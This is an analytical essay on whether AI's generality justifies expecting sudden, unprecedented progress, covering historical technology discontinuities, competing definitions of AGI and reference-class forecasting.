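# What "General" Means in Arguments That AI Is Unprecedented

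## The claim that generality makes AI unlike past technologies

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often start from the history of other technologies. They pick a *reference class*, a set of past cases that resemble the new one, and count how often some event happened in it, which gives the *base rate*. If the question is whether AI will improve in sudden leaps, past technologies make a natural reference class, and the base rate of leaps is low. Undersea cables, particle accelerators and chess programs all improved fairly steadily.

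Some people accept this history and still expect AI to depart from it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Large, sudden jumps are rare in the history of technology.
2. That history consists of narrow measures, such as the speed of a ship or the power of an explosive.
3. AI is general, so a record of narrow measures is a poor guide to it.

The claim depends almost entirely on what "general" means, and people use the word for at least four properties. They may mean that one system does many tasks, that it can handle subjects it wasn't trained on, that it learns new skills from little experience, or that it could do the work people are paid for. A reason to expect sudden progress from one of these properties may not apply to another.

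### How rare large jumps have been

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run prospects of AI, set out to count past jumps. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept expanding until April 2020, a *discontinuity* is an advance that puts some measure of progress far ahead of its past trend. The group gives its size in years. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new design now reaches 800. At the old rate the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the design arrived 95 years early:

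$$\frac{800 - 600\ \text{units}}{2\ \text{units per year}} - 5\ \text{years} = 95\ \text{years}$$

A jump of 10 to 100 years counts as moderate and one of at least 100 years as large, so this design would fall just short of large. The researchers also judged case by case whether a jump was *robust*, meaning that it clearly broke with the earlier trend, because a short or noisy series can show a large jump by chance.

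Whether a technology breaks from the past depends a good deal on how one extends the old trend. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ship sizes had been growing exponentially, it came some 400 years early. But the sizes of British warships, used as the comparison, fit a hyperbola better (a curve that steepens toward a vertical line), and on that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early.

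The 2020 tally covers 38 trends. Ten events produced a large, robust discontinuity in at least one of them: the Pyramid of Djoser, the Great Eastern, the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun (a German artillery piece of the First World War), nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and a ceramic superconductor from 1987. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps.

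On average, a trend saw large robust jumps at a rate of about 0.1% per year, or roughly 1% per decade. These rare jumps were so large that they supplied about 14% of all the progress in the average trend. The yearly rate is useful for estimating whether a particular measure of AI will jump next year. To estimate whether AI will pass a particular level, such as human performance at some job, during a jump, the 14% is more useful. Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes it as the chance that a given level of progress arises in a large robust discontinuity. Grace, the study's lead author, wrote that large jumps had turned out more common than she previously thought, "though still not that common".

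Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers did not choose the 38 trends at random. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they collected about ninety suggestions of technological change that might have been discontinuous, then studied trends that looked likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts therefore offers its frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The data are also rough. Grace expected many small corrections, but would have been surprised if the list of ten events gained or lost more than three.

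The same group, AI Impacts, applied the record to AI in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for AI that matches people at every kind of task.) Its researchers had seen no argument that convinced them a large jump was more likely in AI than the "extremely low base rate for all technologies" would suggest, although they treat the question as open. "Extremely low" describes the yearly rate better than it describes the 14%.

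Two of the 38 trends concern AI itself. The ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 were never more than ten years ahead of trend. AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known image-labelling contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead, measured against just two years of earlier contest results. Grace notes that two trends are not many. People who think generality sets AI apart would add that both trends concern narrow systems, each built for a single task.

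### What a narrow measure leaves out

Nuclear weapons best illustrate what "narrow" means here. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, that figure rose from around 0.5 to around 2. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, reached about 4,500, a jump that AI Impacts equates to roughly seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

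Nuclear weapons brought a jump of seven thousand years in energy per unit of weight, but no clear gain in destruction per dollar. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and Grace reports that using nuclear weapons as explosives was not clearly cheaper than using conventional ones, though the cost estimates are very uncertain.

The first transatlantic telegraph was a similar case. Ships took more than a week to carry a message from New York to London, while the cable could send 98 words in 16 hours. For short messages, this was equivalent to about two thousand years of progress at the previous rate, but ships were still faster for texts longer than about 1,400 words.

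These cases support the second step of the argument, since the record does consist largely of narrow measures, but they do little to support its conclusion. AI Impacts found jumps more often in single features of a product than in measures of its overall performance. If jumps in features tend to disappear once cost and usefulness are included, a broad measure of AI should be smoother than the record. Grace shares the intuition that jumpy narrow trends average out into a smooth one, but doubts whether it holds.

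The doubt comes from cases like the first non-stop Atlantic flight. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying farther since 1903, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when an aeroplane could cover the distance in one hop, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Steady progress in aeroplanes had produced a sudden jump in the speed of the fastest crossing by any means. Someone who expects sudden change from AI could similarly argue that systems will improve steadily until they cross a threshold and suddenly become competitive with people at many things. But they would have to explain the threshold, and saying that AI is general does not yet do that.

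### Amodei's version of the claim

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, made a current version of the generality claim in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The essay is mostly about the risks of AI much more capable than people, but Amodei also uses generality to explain why AI may disrupt work in a way that earlier machines did not.

Amodei starts with farming, where machines first made workers more productive, then took over parts of the job, and eventually did almost all of it. About 250 years ago, 90% of Americans lived on farms; the share is now in the low single digits. People recovered because they could do other things, such as operate factory machines. Amodei suspects that labor markets have always recovered because each shock affected only a small part of the range of human abilities.

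Amodei argues that AI will cover a very wide range of cognitive abilities, perhaps all of them. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law call for similar general intellectual abilities, though the specific knowledge differs. If a technology disrupted only one of these fields, workers could move to the other two, but AI could disrupt all three at once. Amodei adds that because AI increasingly matches "the general cognitive profile of humans", it will also be good at the new jobs that would normally appear as old ones vanish. He concludes that AI is "a general labor substitute for humans".

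This is how Amodei gets from breadth to the replacement of human labor in general, but the step needs some support. A system's range on today's tasks is evidence about today's jobs. The conclusion also covers jobs that do not exist yet, so the system must either apply its abilities to unfamiliar work or learn that work quickly once it appears. Amodei addresses this under the heading "Ability to fill in the gaps". Developers measure what each model does badly, collect tasks that show the weakness, and train the next model on them. For instance, image generators used to draw hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people thought the flaw was inherent in the technology. He reports that developers address nearly every such weakness quickly, often within months.

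If so, developers could extend AI to new jobs even if the models were poor at handling novelty, because the company would adapt them through training. How far this can go depends on how many new tasks turn up, how much data each requires and whether anyone can collect it. The essay gives no figures for any of these. The argument from cognitive breadth also doesn't cover physical work, which Amodei addresses separately by predicting that powerful AI will speed up the development of robots and then control them.

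In a footnote, he anticipates the obvious objection that computers are also general, in a sense, and did not replace human labor across the board. He answers that computers on their own lack the vast majority of human cognitive abilities, even though they far exceed people in a few areas such as arithmetic. This is fair, but in saying it he concedes that a machine can be general in one respect and have none of the effects he expects from AI.

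Amodei describes "a smooth, unyielding increase" in the cognitive capabilities of AI that has continued for about a decade. However steep, this trend contains no discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, because each new system is as capable as past progress would lead us to expect. The shock he expects is in the labor market. He lists the speed of AI progress as a reason for concern separate from breadth, and attributes part of that speed to AI that writes code for AI developers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", dispute even the weaker claim that breadth will make the effects of AI unlike those of earlier technologies.

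### Four senses of "general"

Amodei's argument draws on several properties at once, and it helps to give each its own name.

- *Breadth* is the range of tasks that one system can already do at a stated level.
- *Transfer* is the use of what a system learned in some domains to perform well in a domain it did not train on.
- *Sample-efficient learning* is the gaining of a new skill from little data or experience, usually in comparison with what a person needs.
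- *Labor substitution* is doing the work people are paid for, so that employers could use the system in their place. *Full substitution* means all such work.

Although machines can have the first three separately, people tend to have them together and also do the paid work, which may be why one word seems to cover everything.

A system can have breadth without transfer. If ten thousand narrow programs sat behind a single menu, with one translating Finnish, another filling in tax returns and another playing bridge, the user would see one system that does ten thousand things, but none of the programs would help with a task that wasn't on the menu. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) argues that a large enough collection of narrow capabilities can therefore come close to meeting a definition of AGI that counts tasks, without having whatever the definition was supposed to capture.

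A system can transfer a skill to a new field without being able to do many kinds of tasks. Suppose a program learned to detect worn bearings from engine recordings and then, with no medical data, detected heart murmurs in chest recordings. Its skill would have transferred to a very different field, but the program would still only be able to classify sounds.

Sample-efficient learning can likewise occur without transfer. A small program might work out the rule of a visual puzzle from three solved examples, then wipe its memory before the next one, so that nothing it learns helps it elsewhere. Current AI, as Kriuk describes it, is closer to the opposite combination of wide range and slow learning, and on most tasks it needs several orders of magnitude more experience than a person does.

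Labor substitution is also separable from the other kinds of generality. A rich enough company could record millions of hours of work in every occupation, train a separate model for each, and start over whenever a job changed. If that worked, the models could fully substitute for workers without transfer or sample-efficient learning, though training them would require an enormous amount of data. Conversely, a system can do many tasks without being able to replace the people who do them. Amodei himself warns that writing all of the code is very different from doing a software engineer's job end to end, because engineers also test programs, set up the environments they run in, and manage their deployment.

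Different kinds of generality could lead to different paces of change. A collection of ten thousand separate programs grows one program at a time, so there is no obvious reason for its range to expand suddenly. A system that could learn any job from a week's instruction might add hundreds of skills soon after its release. Both would be "general", but only the second gives much reason to worry that history will be a poor guide.

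### How two papers sort definitions of AGI

Definitions of artificial general intelligence have the same ambiguity. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) places the well-known definitions on a map with two axes. One axis separates systems that can *learn* to do tasks from systems that can *do* them out of the box. The other is scope: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. The paper groups the definitions into three clusters, called Adaptive Generalists (learning efficiency and generalization), Cognitive Mirrors (human-level ability across many domains) and Economic Engines (practical and economic value).

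Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, think the word "general" is a mistake even for people. They say talk of human generality mixes the idea that an average educated adult can do a wide range of things with the idea that human intelligence can specialize in any given task, from medicine to plumbing. Both ideas, they argue, judge human generality by a standard based on human abilities. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history, plays badly compared with an ordinary chess program. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of any of these, and so can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

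Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts definitions by what each one counts as an achievement, and arrives at five families:

- performance on tasks
- economic substitution for workers
- position on a graded scale of capability
- a match with the profile of human mental abilities that psychologists test
- efficiency in acquiring new skills

A sixth position is that no threshold should be set. He then tests a common claim, that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against each family of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim could pass under task performance if one accepts the choice of tasks, but it failed under the graded scale, the psychological profile and skill acquisition. Under the economic family, he could reach no verdict without evidence that AI was broadly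 replacing workers. Systems have improved a great deal since, so the individual verdicts may have changed, but they differed because the definitions did.

Both schemes group transfer and sample-efficient learning under learning, although the forgetful puzzle-solver has one and lacks the other. Labor substitution has its own family in both, and Aguilera Briones gives a good reason for separating it. A system can displace a worker because it is cheap and easy to scale, without matching human cognition at all, and it can match human cognition in areas where nobody earns a wage.

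Forecasts vary greatly with the definition used. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares two answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Rewording the question without changing the definition can move such estimates by 10 to 15 years, which is too little to explain most of the 69-year gap.

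## When a difference justifies setting a base rate aside

Every new technology differs from earlier ones. The printing press, penicillin and the breech-loading rifle were all novel in important ways, but Grace reports no robust discontinuity in the trends that AI Impacts checked for them. So someone who wants to set the base rate aside because AI is general and past technologies weren't needs a reason to think that this difference makes discontinuities more likely.

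### The outside view and its main difficulty

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo gave the classic warning against treating one's own case as special. People tend to see each problem as unique, so they forecast from a plan or scenario and neglect statistics on past cases. Kahneman and Lovallo called this the *inside view*. Someone who takes the *outside view* ignores most details of the case and looks at how similar cases turned out.

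Their best-known example comes from Kahneman's own work. In 1976 he was on a team writing a school course on decision making, and its members guessed that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. As Collins recounts in *The outside view*, the expert said that about 40% had never finished, that the rest had taken seven to ten years, and that this team was slightly below average. Moments earlier, the expert's own guess had been about as low as everyone else's. The team finished after eight years, and its textbook went unused.

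The expert had an obvious reference class, other curriculum teams, but most forecasters have several to choose from. A forty-year-old who smokes, runs marathons and lives in Japan belongs to three groups with different death rates, and none is obviously the right one for estimating that person's risk of dying. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*.

The philosopher Alan Hájek divides the reference class problem in two in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007). The metaphysical problem is what makes one of these figures the person's true probability of dying. Hájek answers that a probability always depends on a condition. There is a probability given that someone smokes and another given that someone runs, and there needn't be an unconditional one. The epistemological problem is which of the figures should guide what people believe and do, and Hájek concedes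 that this problem remains. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) describes statistical methods that reduce the problem efficiently for people who make many predictions at once, but those methods can't solve it for a single case, such as the development of AI.

Hájek's way of putting it does help to state what people disagree about. Nobody needs to decide whether AI is "really" a technology or something else. They need to decide whether these two probabilities differ, and by how much:

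$$P(\text{jump} \mid \text{technology}) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{jump} \mid \text{technology that is general})$$

### Three conditions

A feature of AI is a good reason to depart from the base rate if it meets three conditions:

1. The feature changes the chance or the size of jumps, by a route that someone can state.
2. The past cases lack it.
3. AI has it, or is about to.

The first intercontinental missile is a case where a difference justified setting a base rate aside. Until 1957, the fastest way to deliver a weapon across the Atlantic was by aeroplane. A ballistic missile coasts unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to reach roughly 7,000 knots to get across at all. In the late 1950s, that minimum speed was hundreds of years ahead of the trend. The missile cut the shortest delivery time between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. Grace thinks an observer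 who watched rockets improve faster than aeroplanes could plausibly have predicted the jump. Such an observer would have been right to set aside the steady record of ships and aeroplanes, because they could cross the ocean slowly and a missile could not.

Many true statements about AI don't explain why a base rate shouldn't apply to it. AI may be the first technology that can hold a conversation, but it takes a further argument to show that this would lead to sudden progress.

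Other features of AI could cause a jump but also appear in the past cases. Developers spend enormous sums on AI, and a burst of spending can cause a jump, as the Manhattan Project probably did. But the Manhattan Project is in AI Impacts' data, so the base rate already reflects some bursts of spending. A forecaster who thinks spending matters should check whether jumps were more common in the past cases with heavy spending.

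Even among past technologies, narrowing the class in this way can make a large difference. Grace separates 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, from the other 22. If one includes the jumps that were not robust, the product features averaged 2 large discontinuities per trend, nearly seven times the average of 0.3 for the others.

The condition about timing matters because a feature that AI will acquire in 2060 is no reason to expect a jump in 2030. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the "normal technology" view of Narayanan and Kapoor, AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, and bases most of its disagreement on that. Critics can dispute both the mechanism and the date. They can also ask how new the feature is, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers.

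A feature could also meet all three conditions and make jumps rarer.

### How much a multiplier changes

Suppose that some feature does make jumps more likely. AI Impacts counted an average of 0.001 large robust jumps per trend per year. If jumps arrive independently and at a steady rate, and the feature multiplies that rate by $k$, the chance of at least one in ten years is

$$1 - e^{-0.001 \times k \times 10}$$

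| How many times as likely the feature makes jumps | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 1% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 70 | 50% |

When the multiplier is small, the probability grows almost in proportion to it. With a multiplier of 50, the probability is below 50%, because some decades would have two or more jumps. Anyone who thinks a particular measure of AI will probably make a large jump within ten years therefore needs to point to one or more features that together make jumps about 70 times as likely as usual.

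The estimate is higher if one starts from the 14% of progress that came in large robust jumps, which is the better figure for estimating whether AI will pass a given level during a jump. Getting from 1% to 14% in the ten-year calculation would take a multiplier of about 15. So the choice between two base rates from one study can matter more than a fivefold adjustment to either.

The same multiplier also has a much larger effect on the 14%. Say that an average trend gains 14 units from large jumps and 86 from everything else. If jumps of the same size came five times as often, they would supply 70 units, and their share would be

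$$\frac{70}{70 + 86} \approx 45\%$$

This is rough, since the 14% is an average over very different trends. But it suggests that a feature could make a given milestone almost 50% likely to arrive in a jump, whenever it comes, even if a jump in the next decade remains unlikely.

### A sample nobody chose for its jumps

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the bias in how AI Impacts chose its trends. He took 50 technologies, from aviation and nuclear power to roller coasters and perpetual motion machines, from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. Sempere read about each, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies.

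The 24% share covers the whole history of a technology, while the 0.1% figure is a yearly rate. Sempere guessed that a third of his big jumps would count as large and robust by AI Impacts' standards, which leaves 4 in 50, or roughly 10%. For the technologies that did jump, leaving out printing, the first big jump came on average 88 years after the technology began or after 1750, whichever was later. That is about 1% a year. Multiplying 10% by 1% gives 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts found.

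The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the one-third is a guess and one person made the judgments. Someone who had worked on the AI Impacts study offered a partial check, commenting that the group had investigated eight of the 50 technologies and that Sempere had listed seven of those eight as plausibly having big jumps. The group's own data showed discontinuities in three.

The same commenter pointed out that some of Sempere's categories, such as robotics, are broad, while others, such as condoms, are narrow. A broad field contains many technologies, so one would expect at least one of them to have jumped. Sempere then sorted his list by breadth and found big jumps in 24% of the broad categories and 24% of the others, though medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad group (29% against 10%). These 50 cases are weak evidence, and a broad field isn't the same thing as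 a single system that does many tasks, but the results don't support the idea that breadth itself brings big jumps.

For AI, Sempere raised his estimates to a 30% chance that it ever has a large robust discontinuity and, if it does, a chance of perhaps 2% a year. Over ten years this comes to between 5% and 6%, close to the fivefold case in the table. He called the adjustment unprincipled and based it on forecasting experience. The only specific reason he gave was that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, was "maybe a discontinuity".

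Commenters disputed that too. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about ten times as many as the largest earlier language model, but it predicted text about as well as existing trends implied for a model of its size. One commenter calculated that a secret project spending $1 trillion on AI, about 10,000 times as much as the projects of the time, would have been slightly less than four years ahead of trend, because developers were already expanding their training runs quickly. AI Impacts would not have recorded even a moderate discontinuity. In a field moving this fast, an advance can greatly expand what people can do and still be only a few years ahead of trend.

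### Ability, effects and pace

That calculation points to an ambiguity in the base rate. People who worry about sudden progress may mean a jump in what a technology can do, a jump in its effects on the world, or a lasting change in how fast it improves. AI Impacts mostly measured what technologies can do.

A large jump in ability can have little effect. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile, but its payload was small, its barrel wore out quickly, and it could barely be aimed at anything smaller than a city. The Great Eastern, despite its size, never filled its holds and lost money for years.

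Steady growth in ability can also have sudden effects. One critic of Sempere's approach asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the point of view of Tokugawa Japan or the Aztecs. A European shipbuilder could have plotted smooth progress, but that curve would not have helped the people the ships reached. Amodei similarly forecasts smooth growth in cognitive ability and a shock to the labor market, so a low base rate of jumps in ability is a weak argument against his forecast.

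Lasting changes in the rate of progress seem to be fairly common. Grace found a relatively sharp change in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace made this count at a glance and wanted someone to check it before relying on it. The brightness of artificial light had been growing by around half a percent a year. At about the time of a large but not robust jump in 1943, growth sped up, averaging 90% a year over the next 65 years. The superconductor of 1987 worked at above 90 kelvin, and by 1988 related materials had reached about 125. If the pattern is real, a jump in AI would suggest that more fast progress will follow.

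A change of pace can matter more than a jump. If a technology starts to improve three times as fast as before, after five years it has made fifteen years of progress and is ten years ahead of its old trend. If it advanced in yearly steps, each step would add only two years to that lead, so someone looking for jumps of ten years or more wouldn't see one until the gap had built up. A feature of AI that sped up progress in this way could be very important without changing the base rate of jumps.

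### Who gets to pick the class

Even people who accept all of this can argue about which past cases to count. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded AI Futures Project, proposed that forecasters stop using the term "outside view" and name the specific method they were using, because the term had come to cover extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, correcting for supposed biases and distrusting claims that sound strange. He noticed that people described the same model of AI timelines as both an outside view and an inside view. The evidence that outside views work comes from studies of reference classes, and Kokotajlo thought the other methods were getting undeserved credibility from it.

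Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could improve very abruptly, replied that people would start calling everything a reference class. He suggested treating a comparison as a mere analogy when the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. Forecasting from a reference class works well when the new case is of the same kind as the old ones, as when people use how late they were with Christmas presents in other years to predict how late they will be this year.

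AI Impacts' collection holds up better under this rule than one might expect, because its members have so little in common. It would be hard to show that a language model differs more from a telegraph cable than a telegraph cable does from a pyramid. But overall resemblance is probably the wrong measure. The missile resembled an aeroplane in many ways, and a single difference between them produced the jump.

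Yudkowsky had a longer exchange in 2021 with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expected AI to improve fairly continuously. Christiano predicted that progress in AI would look like past progress in AI, and that technology in general would keep behaving as it had. Yudkowsky thought that artificial general intelligence belonged with natural selection and the emergence of humans, but that even these cases were too few and too different to yield a proper base rate. Christiano asked why that set didn't also include chimpanzees and current AI. He also pointed out that batteries, solar panels and microscopes improve without surprises year after year, so Yudkowsky needed an argument based on a feature of AI that those technologies lack.

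Yudkowsky complained that believers in gradual progress decide only after the fact where their rule applies. His example, which he had heard second-hand, was that Steve Jobs looked for a successor nearly as good as himself and failed, although Apple could pay almost anything and had billions of people to choose from. Yudkowsky thought the same style of reasoning would have predicted many near-equals. Christiano replied that his claim was about technologies, on measures that people care about or track, and that he saw no reason to extend it to individual talent.

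Others in the discussion came closer to identifying what would settle the question. Rob Bensinger compared using the base rate for all technologies to standing in a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books. Once someone knows what kind of thing they are dealing with, he argued, the general rate no longer matters. Holden Karnofsky wondered how anyone who reasoned this way could avoid believing a great many start-ups, whose plans to transform an industry also depend on facts about a particular field. Rohin Shah agreed that a bomb based on entirely new physics would justify a large departure from the record of earlier bombs, but he didn't see anything in AI equivalent to the new physics.

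A forecaster can compare several classes instead of defending one. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Zach Freitas-Groff, 2023) does this for the dangers of superhuman AI. Its figures are for extinction and loss of control, so they can't stand in for a rate of jumps, but they show how much the choice of class can matter. Averaged over the estimates in each class, the fifty-year chance of extinction was about 0.005% if AI resembles other proposed threats to humanity, such as asteroids and engineered diseases. It was about 4% if AI resembles past inventions that seemed threatening, and nearly 7% if people would fare as other species do when a more intelligent one appears. The highest of these is more than a thousand times the lowest. The method of averaging also matters, since using a geometric mean lowers the 7% to about 0.5%.

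Depending on how the classes were combined, Freitas-Groff's starting estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The starting estimates of the share of humanity's current resources that AI would come to control ranged from 5% to 60%.

Critics call this exercise "reference-class tennis" because each side can always respond with another class. Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but not very damaging. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the spread of results suggests what range is reasonable. The comparison also shows which class one must rely on to reach a high or low number. In his results, the more weight one gives to what humans did to other animals, the more worried one should be about AI.

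## Breadth: how many tasks one system covers

Sempere's list gave no sign that broad fields have more big jumps than narrow ones, but a broad field such as robotics contains many separate inventions, whereas people who call AI broad usually mean that a single system can do many tasks. Measuring a system's breadth requires deciding which tasks to count and how well the system must do them, and the main definitions differ a lot on both.

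### Counting every possible task

The broadest definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which describes intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, and an *environment* is whatever responds to those actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins the coins if the guess is correct. The player should always guess one if the coins are fair, but another guess may win more often if they are biased, and an intelligent player will notice this after a while.

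Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
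- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

The sum covers infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence.

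Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess against Garry Kasparov, scores very low on this measure because it earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment, which has a small weight, and next to nothing anywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude program that records which actions have earned rewards after each observation and usually repeats the best one. The crude program scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. They also point out that Kasparov would still play well if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

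A high score on this measure requires both breadth, as defined earlier, and learning. The agent has to find out how each environment works while it is already playing, and it loses reward in the meantime.

The formula is also hard to use. No program can compute $K$ exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. The weights are disputed too. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the focus on decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The choice of weights matters to anyone concerned with jobs, because a full description of nursing would take so many bits that nursing would have almost no influence on the score.

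### Columns and levels

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a more practical approach with the Levels of AGI framework, a grid with rows for performance and two columns for generality. As *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces them, a *narrow* system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a *general* one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning new skills. The grid also includes things that aren't AI. A calculator is classed as narrow, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that distributes small tasks to people, is classed as general.

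The rows compare a system with skilled adults. A system is "competent" at the 50th percentile, "expert" at the 90th, "virtuoso" at the 99th, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is rated "virtuoso" in the narrow column. A system must reach the 50th percentile on most tasks to be rated "competent" in the general column. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel wrote in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that no system had done so yet.

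A system that can do half of all office work is hard to place in a grid with only two columns, narrow and general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI* therefore adds a middle column, "broad", for systems that handle diverse and complex tasks in several domains. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade the generality of AI agents on five levels. The number of levels affects how sudden progress looks. If a system gained one skill a week for ten years, a two-column grid would show no change for most of that time and then a leap from narrow to general. A five-level scale would show several smaller steps, and a count of skills would show a straight line.

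All of these schemes need tests that cover the range they describe. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the 2023 framework, reports that existing tests miss part of the breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. It proposes a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities an AGI should match, as a basis for better tests. Until such tests exist, it will be hard to tell which level of generality a system has reached, even if everyone agrees on the levels.

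### Whether human breadth is the right standard

The taxonomy takes people as its standard of generality, and Goldfeder and colleagues think this is a mistake. Besides pointing out that people are bad at chess, they cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning method is best for every problem. They also argue that because resources are limited, a system that uses its energy on a few tasks will do better at them than one that spreads the same energy over many. With infinitely many tasks, each would get almost nothing, so they consider Legg and Hutter's definition unachievable.

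Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped to popularize the term AGI, accepts in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that limited resources probably rule out unlimited generality. He also thinks it unlikely that people have the most generality possible. He claims only that they have more of it than the AI programs of 2023 did, and apparently more than other animals.

Human breadth seems to be the right kind for the argument about base rates. Someone who thinks AI will be more disruptive than the steamship because it is general only needs AI to handle a large share of what people do, not every computable problem, most of which nobody will ever want solved. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people are very useful without being general. Their objection to the word "general" is a good one, but it does little to weaken the forecast.

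The argument about resources is more relevant because it predicts that specialized systems will beat broad ones at any given task. That prediction did badly for language. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a late 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, describes how models trained simply to predict the next piece of text from the web overtook specialized models on many language tasks. Specialized systems still exist, including some for writing code, but most leading developers now try to build one model that does everything. This is compatible with the theorem, which covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn, whereas the tasks people care about share a lot of structure.

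### What one model covers in late 2026

A single model can now do a large part of what people do at a computer. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists computer use, web browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work as areas the model covers. The model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. It can also do everyday chores, such as filling in online forms, updating customer records and organizing a calendar. OpenAI says it can also draft research summaries in an email, plot scientific data, and build and test a website. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, it scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

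Part of this range comes from the *harness*, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as accepting text and images but producing only text. Such a model can book a flight only if other software turns its text into clicks. Adding a tool to the harness can quickly widen the system's range without changing the model.

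The biggest omission is physical work. OpenAI's list contains no nursing, plumbing or cooking, and the general column of the 2023 framework excludes physical tasks by definition. That column does include learning new skills, where the evidence is less favorable than the test scores above. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported little sign that models improved when they played the same complex board game repeatedly. Models are also weak at some tasks within the fields they cover, so a list of fields makes their abilities look more even than they are.

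### Why an average is smoother than its parts

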